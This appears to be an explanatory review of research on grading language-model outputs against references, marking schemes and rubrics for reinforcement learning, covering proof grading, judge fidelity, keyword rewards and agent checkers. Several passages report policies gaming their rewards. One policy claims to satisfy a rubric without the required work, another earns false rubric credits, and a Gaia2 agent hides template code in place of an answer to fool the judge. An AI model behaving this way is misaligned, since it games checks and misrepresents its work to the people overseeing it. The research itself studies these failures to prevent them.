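A reference solution helped every model, but a marking scheme helped much more. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone, and the difference is within the margin of error. With the other models, adding the reference made the grading more generous. Gemini's scores, for example, went from an average of 0.15 points too high to 0.63 points too high.

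The marking schemes gave o3 an advantage in this test because the experts had used the same ones. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for each problem, its grades moved further from the experts'. The improvement therefore comes partly from using these experts' criteria and only partly from evaluating the proofs better. When more than one expert graded a proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. With both materials, o3 was within a point of the experts 76.5% of the time.

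The extra material mattered most when grading bad proofs. Without it, o3 overrated proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. The best grader, which combined five runs of o3, still sometimes rewarded proofs that had false central claims but followed the marking scheme's structure or used sophisticated methods.

### Proofs that take another route

A marking scheme based on one proof can take points from a correct proof that uses a different approach. Ma and colleagues compared a grading prompt that allowed equivalent steps with one that penalized any deviation from the scheme. The flexible prompt worked better for o3, with an average error of 0.96 points, compared with 1.10 for the strict prompt. The strict prompt worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, apparently because weaker graders accept too many steps as equivalent when the prompt allows it.

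*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a reference that takes the same approach as the response, so the doubling proof would ideally be compared with another doubling proof. It collects many solutions to each problem, groups similar ones, and finds the group closest to the response. It then breaks a solution from that group into steps, assigns points to them, and grades the response.

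They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of proofs, again measuring the average error in points on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Grading method | 2025 olympiad problems | Older shortlisted problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Closest reference and a scheme based on its milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

As in the other study, most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. Averaging several runs of the simple grader gave no consistent benefit, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. The simple grader already distinguished complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but it gave too many points for partial progress.

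*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much harder proofs are to grade than short answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 short answers and wrongly accepted only one. For proofs, it received a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average scores for 14 models correlated with human scores at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87.

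Those correlations are limited evidence of how well the graders would work in training, because each score is an average over 30 problems, which cancels out many individual errors, while reinforcement learning uses the score of each proof. In a separate test on individual proofs, with no reference or guidelines, the best model assigned only 54.0% to the correct one of four categories. Because the tests differ in both averaging and the information given to the grader, comparing their results doesn't show how much a reference helps. Luong and colleagues also found that the grader with a reference sometimes missed major logical errors and was too harsh on unusual but correct proofs. All these graders date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably make smaller errors.

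### Partial points as a reward

Marking schemes are already used to compute training rewards. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, using about 5,000 problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, including common mistakes that should earn no marks, and GPT-OSS-20B graded the proofs. Qwen3 models of similar or moderately larger size couldn't reliably apply every part of the schemes.

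During GRPO training, the reward and the scores on two separate proof tests rose. The finished model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, far above other models of its size, but it had also learned from a much larger model's proofs and from a method for refining its own work. This kind of reward can therefore be part of a successful training process, but how much it contributed here is unknown.

Partial points let the policy learn from problems it can't yet solve completely, because a proof with three points gets a higher advantage than one with none. But they carry the same risk as probability rewards. If all eight proofs in a group deserve no points and the judge gives one of them a single point out of seven, GRPO gives that proof the same advantage as if it had earned all seven.

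Ma and colleagues tested their grader by having it choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only labeled proofs "correct" or "incorrect" and 4.62 for the best possible choices. This is only weak evidence of how the grader would hold up in training, because a policy has no chance to learn the grader's weaknesses when the proofs are already written.

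### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that write an explanation before choosing the better of two responses. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the kinder reply, but its stated reason is that the reply has bullet points. A policy trained with this judge could learn to use bullet points rather than to be kind.

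To detect such cases, Lai and colleagues compare the judge's reasons with reference reasons. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, finds the decisive differences named in the reference, checks whether the judge mentioned them, and rules that the two sets of reasons match or don't. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match. The fidelity score is the share of all cases in which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

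fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were right 74.7% and 74.1% of the time. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's, so their fidelity scores were about 31% and 44%. When each judge was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

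Across seven judges, the fidelity score correlated with the trained policies' average performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the test set, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. This is strong evidence that accuracy can miss something important. But seven judges are too few to establish how well fidelity predicts training results in general, especially since most came from one model family and all were used to train the same policy model.

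Lai and colleagues then trained judges with a reward of 1 only if both the verdict and the reasons were right. They rewarded the comparison judges for the verdict alone.

| Judge trained from Qwen3-14B | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | Average score of the trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Reward for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
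| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's verdicts slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided which of the judge's reasons matched them in the tests, so a judge could score well by giving reasons like Gemini's. For two of the three test sets, Gemini was given the correct verdict and asked to justify it. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same choice.

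These judges compared two responses without a reference answer. The same correlations may not hold for a judge that compares a final answer with a reference, such as 524287 with 524288, where there is usually only one relevant reason for the verdict. The method seems more useful for proofs and open-ended answers, where a judge could base its verdict on many wrong reasons.

### Turning a reference response into small checks

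For open-ended text, Echo-N1 asked a judge whether a reply was better than a reference reply. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLVRR, a method that removes the judge from the training loop by turning the reference into checks that a program can run.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points of the reference and picks out short keywords for each one. During training, a program finds those keywords in the policy's response and compares their order with the order in the reference. For each key point,

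score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

A common subsequence is a series of keywords that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with others in between. The content reward is the average over all key points.

Suppose a question asks why the sky is blue, and the keywords for one point are "sunlight", "air molecules", "scatter" and "blue". A response that contains all but "air molecules", in the right order, scores 3/4 = 0.75. Repeating "blue" three more times lengthens its list to six keywords and lowers the score to 3/6 = 0.5. But the false sentence "Sunlight makes air molecules scatter everything except blue" scores 1, because the program checks only the keywords and their order.

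Small Python programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini, compute a separate style reward by checking features such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards. To allow for different good answers, Jiang and colleagues use three references per question and take the best match for each key point.

They trained Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 questions and averaged the results over five tests of open-ended responses.

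| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Reward for word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini judging against a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR did best, and its checks added only 0.71% to the computation compared with random rewards. RLVRR and BLEU both measure overlap with a reference, so RLVRR's better result suggests that choosing the important words matters. A policy can't get an empty response past a keyword program, but it could learn to put the right words in false or useless sentences, and high average scores on these tests don't rule that out.

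### A growing share of false credits

A rubric lets a language model judge an answer's meaning one criterion at a time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against such a judge on medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% of both.

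Every 25 steps, the team looked at criteria that the judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. They counted one of these judgments as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so the true error rates may be higher.

| Judge and subject | Wrong share of new credits, early in training | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, medicine | 39% | 65% |
| Weak, science | 63% | 75% |
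| Strong, medicine | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, about two thirds of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited to the medical policy were ones it hadn't met. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

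The judges made three main kinds of mistake. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion (36.0%), assumed it included something it never stated (34.6%), or accepted a related idea in place of the required one (29.4%). The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit. As training went on, a policy increasingly produced responses claiming to satisfy the rubric, and the judge could give them high scores even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The researchers flagged responses with such claims. Scores fell when a model regraded them under instructions to give no credit for the claims alone and to support each content criterion it marked as met with a quotation. Requiring quotations is a sensible precaution for any rubric, although a judge can still quote a passage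 that doesn't show that the criterion was met.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how probable the policy found those responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

This negative number moves toward zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. Within each run, it had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could use it to decide when to bring in a more expensive check, but four main runs are limited evidence for a stopping rule.

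### Why a stronger judge didn't repair the rubric

The strong judge prevented the growth in false credits, but the policy's responses still got worse in ways the rubric didn't measure. For the medical policy, judge models on the panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%.

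| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for presence but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for errors and unwanted content. Responses became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

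It is easy to list the facts a good medical answer should contain, but much harder to list everything it shouldn't. A judge can therefore apply every listed criterion correctly and still reward a long answer containing a mistake that no criterion mentions, and using a stronger judge doesn't fix this.

Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy with a rebalanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each setup only once. HealthBench doesn't settle the matter, because it also uses rubrics and puts 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria. Comparing some responses without the rubric during training would help, since a better judge using the same rubric would miss this kind of decline.

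### Comparing an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with apps for email, messages, calendars and shopping, and pairs each task with a reference list of actions. The checker compares the agent's actions with this list only if they change something, such as sending an email or deleting an appointment. It ignores actions that only read information, because an agent can search in many ways.

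The program first checks that the agent used the same tools the same number of times as in the reference. It then matches the actions one by one. Exact details, such as which email the agent answered, must be identical. For free text, a language model decides whether the agent's message is equivalent to the reference message. The program also checks that each action happened after those it depends on and, where the task sets a time, within the allowed window.

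On 450 trajectories labeled by people, this combination was much more reliable than giving the whole record to the same language model at once.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Rules, with a language model for text | 98% | 99% | 95% |

If the reference uses the Chats app and the agent sends the same message through the Messages app, the rules fail the agent. A valid proof that takes a different route from the reference poses the same problem. The designers handle it by writing tasks precise enough to leave little room for alternatives.

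Even so, a policy learned to fool an early version of the checker on search tasks, where the only action to compare is the agent's final message to the user. The rules about order, timing and exact details barely applied there, so the reward depended mainly on the language model's judgment of that message.

In one task, the agent had to find the contact who appeared most often in the user's calendar. Its message announced a result but contained a long block of template code with nested conditions in place of the name. The judge accepted the message even though it gave no answer. During training, the policy had put increasingly complex code into these messages until the judge could no longer assess them correctly.

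Froger and colleagues added a style check, the same for every task, on whether the text looked like a normal message to a user. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking without improving the comparison with the reference. They don't report how many runs they tried, and a policy might eventually find a message that passes both checks.
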